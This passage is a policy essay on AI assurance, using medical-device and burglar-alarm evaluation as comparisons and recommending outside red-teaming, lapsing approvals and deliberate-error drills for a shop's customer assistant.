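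Anderson estimates that infusion pumps, which deliver drugs to hospital patients, kill about as many people as cars do, often because a nurse presses the wrong button. He shows two pumps with the same model name that use different keys to raise the dose. The American regulator has about half a day of engineering time per device, and its engineers read documents without handling the device. By comparison, Anderson and his colleagues had two person-weeks to evaluate a burglar alarm for small shops and houses.

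Legal duties could make this worse for AI, because the Act requires a monitoring plan before anyone has agreed how to monitor well. *Monitoring AI Systems In Production* (Gauci, 2026) points out this gap. A provider could write a long plan, measure whatever its servers already record, and formally comply without monitoring well.

*You Cannot Inspect Safety Into a System*, a post on a European Commission discussion site, raises a more basic objection: tests, red teams and filters for AI are all forms of inspection, which finds defects but doesn't prevent them. The post draws on W. Edwards Deming, the American statistician who told Japanese manufacturers in 1950 to stop relying on inspection for quality. It proposes a way of stabilising the model's internal workings, but the writer's own team is developing the method, so some scepticism is warranted. A reader, Remy Wehrung, replied that mature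 high-stakes industries combine safe design, monitoring during use and later oversight.

Wehrung's description fits the furniture shop well. The refund cap and the approved text on wall fixings are design choices that prevent certain failures whatever the model writes. The 30,000 tests are inspection. A case consisting only of test results would deserve the criticism.

The paperwork objection is right about many existing schemes, but without a written case, the people who want to launch usually also decide that the evidence is good enough. To make the written case more reliable, the shop should have someone outside the team try to break the actual assistant, with at least the two weeks that a burglar alarm gets. The approval should lapse when the model changes, and findings that call for withdrawal must lead to it. Anderson reports that German testing laboratories have been willing to withdraw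 certificates for locks and safes as attacks improved, while American ones seem reluctant, perhaps because they fear lawsuits.

The shop can also test its assurance case by introducing a deliberate error. A manager could change the returns period to 60 days in a copy of the assistant, run a day's worth of old questions through it, and check whether anyone notices by the fifth wrong answer.
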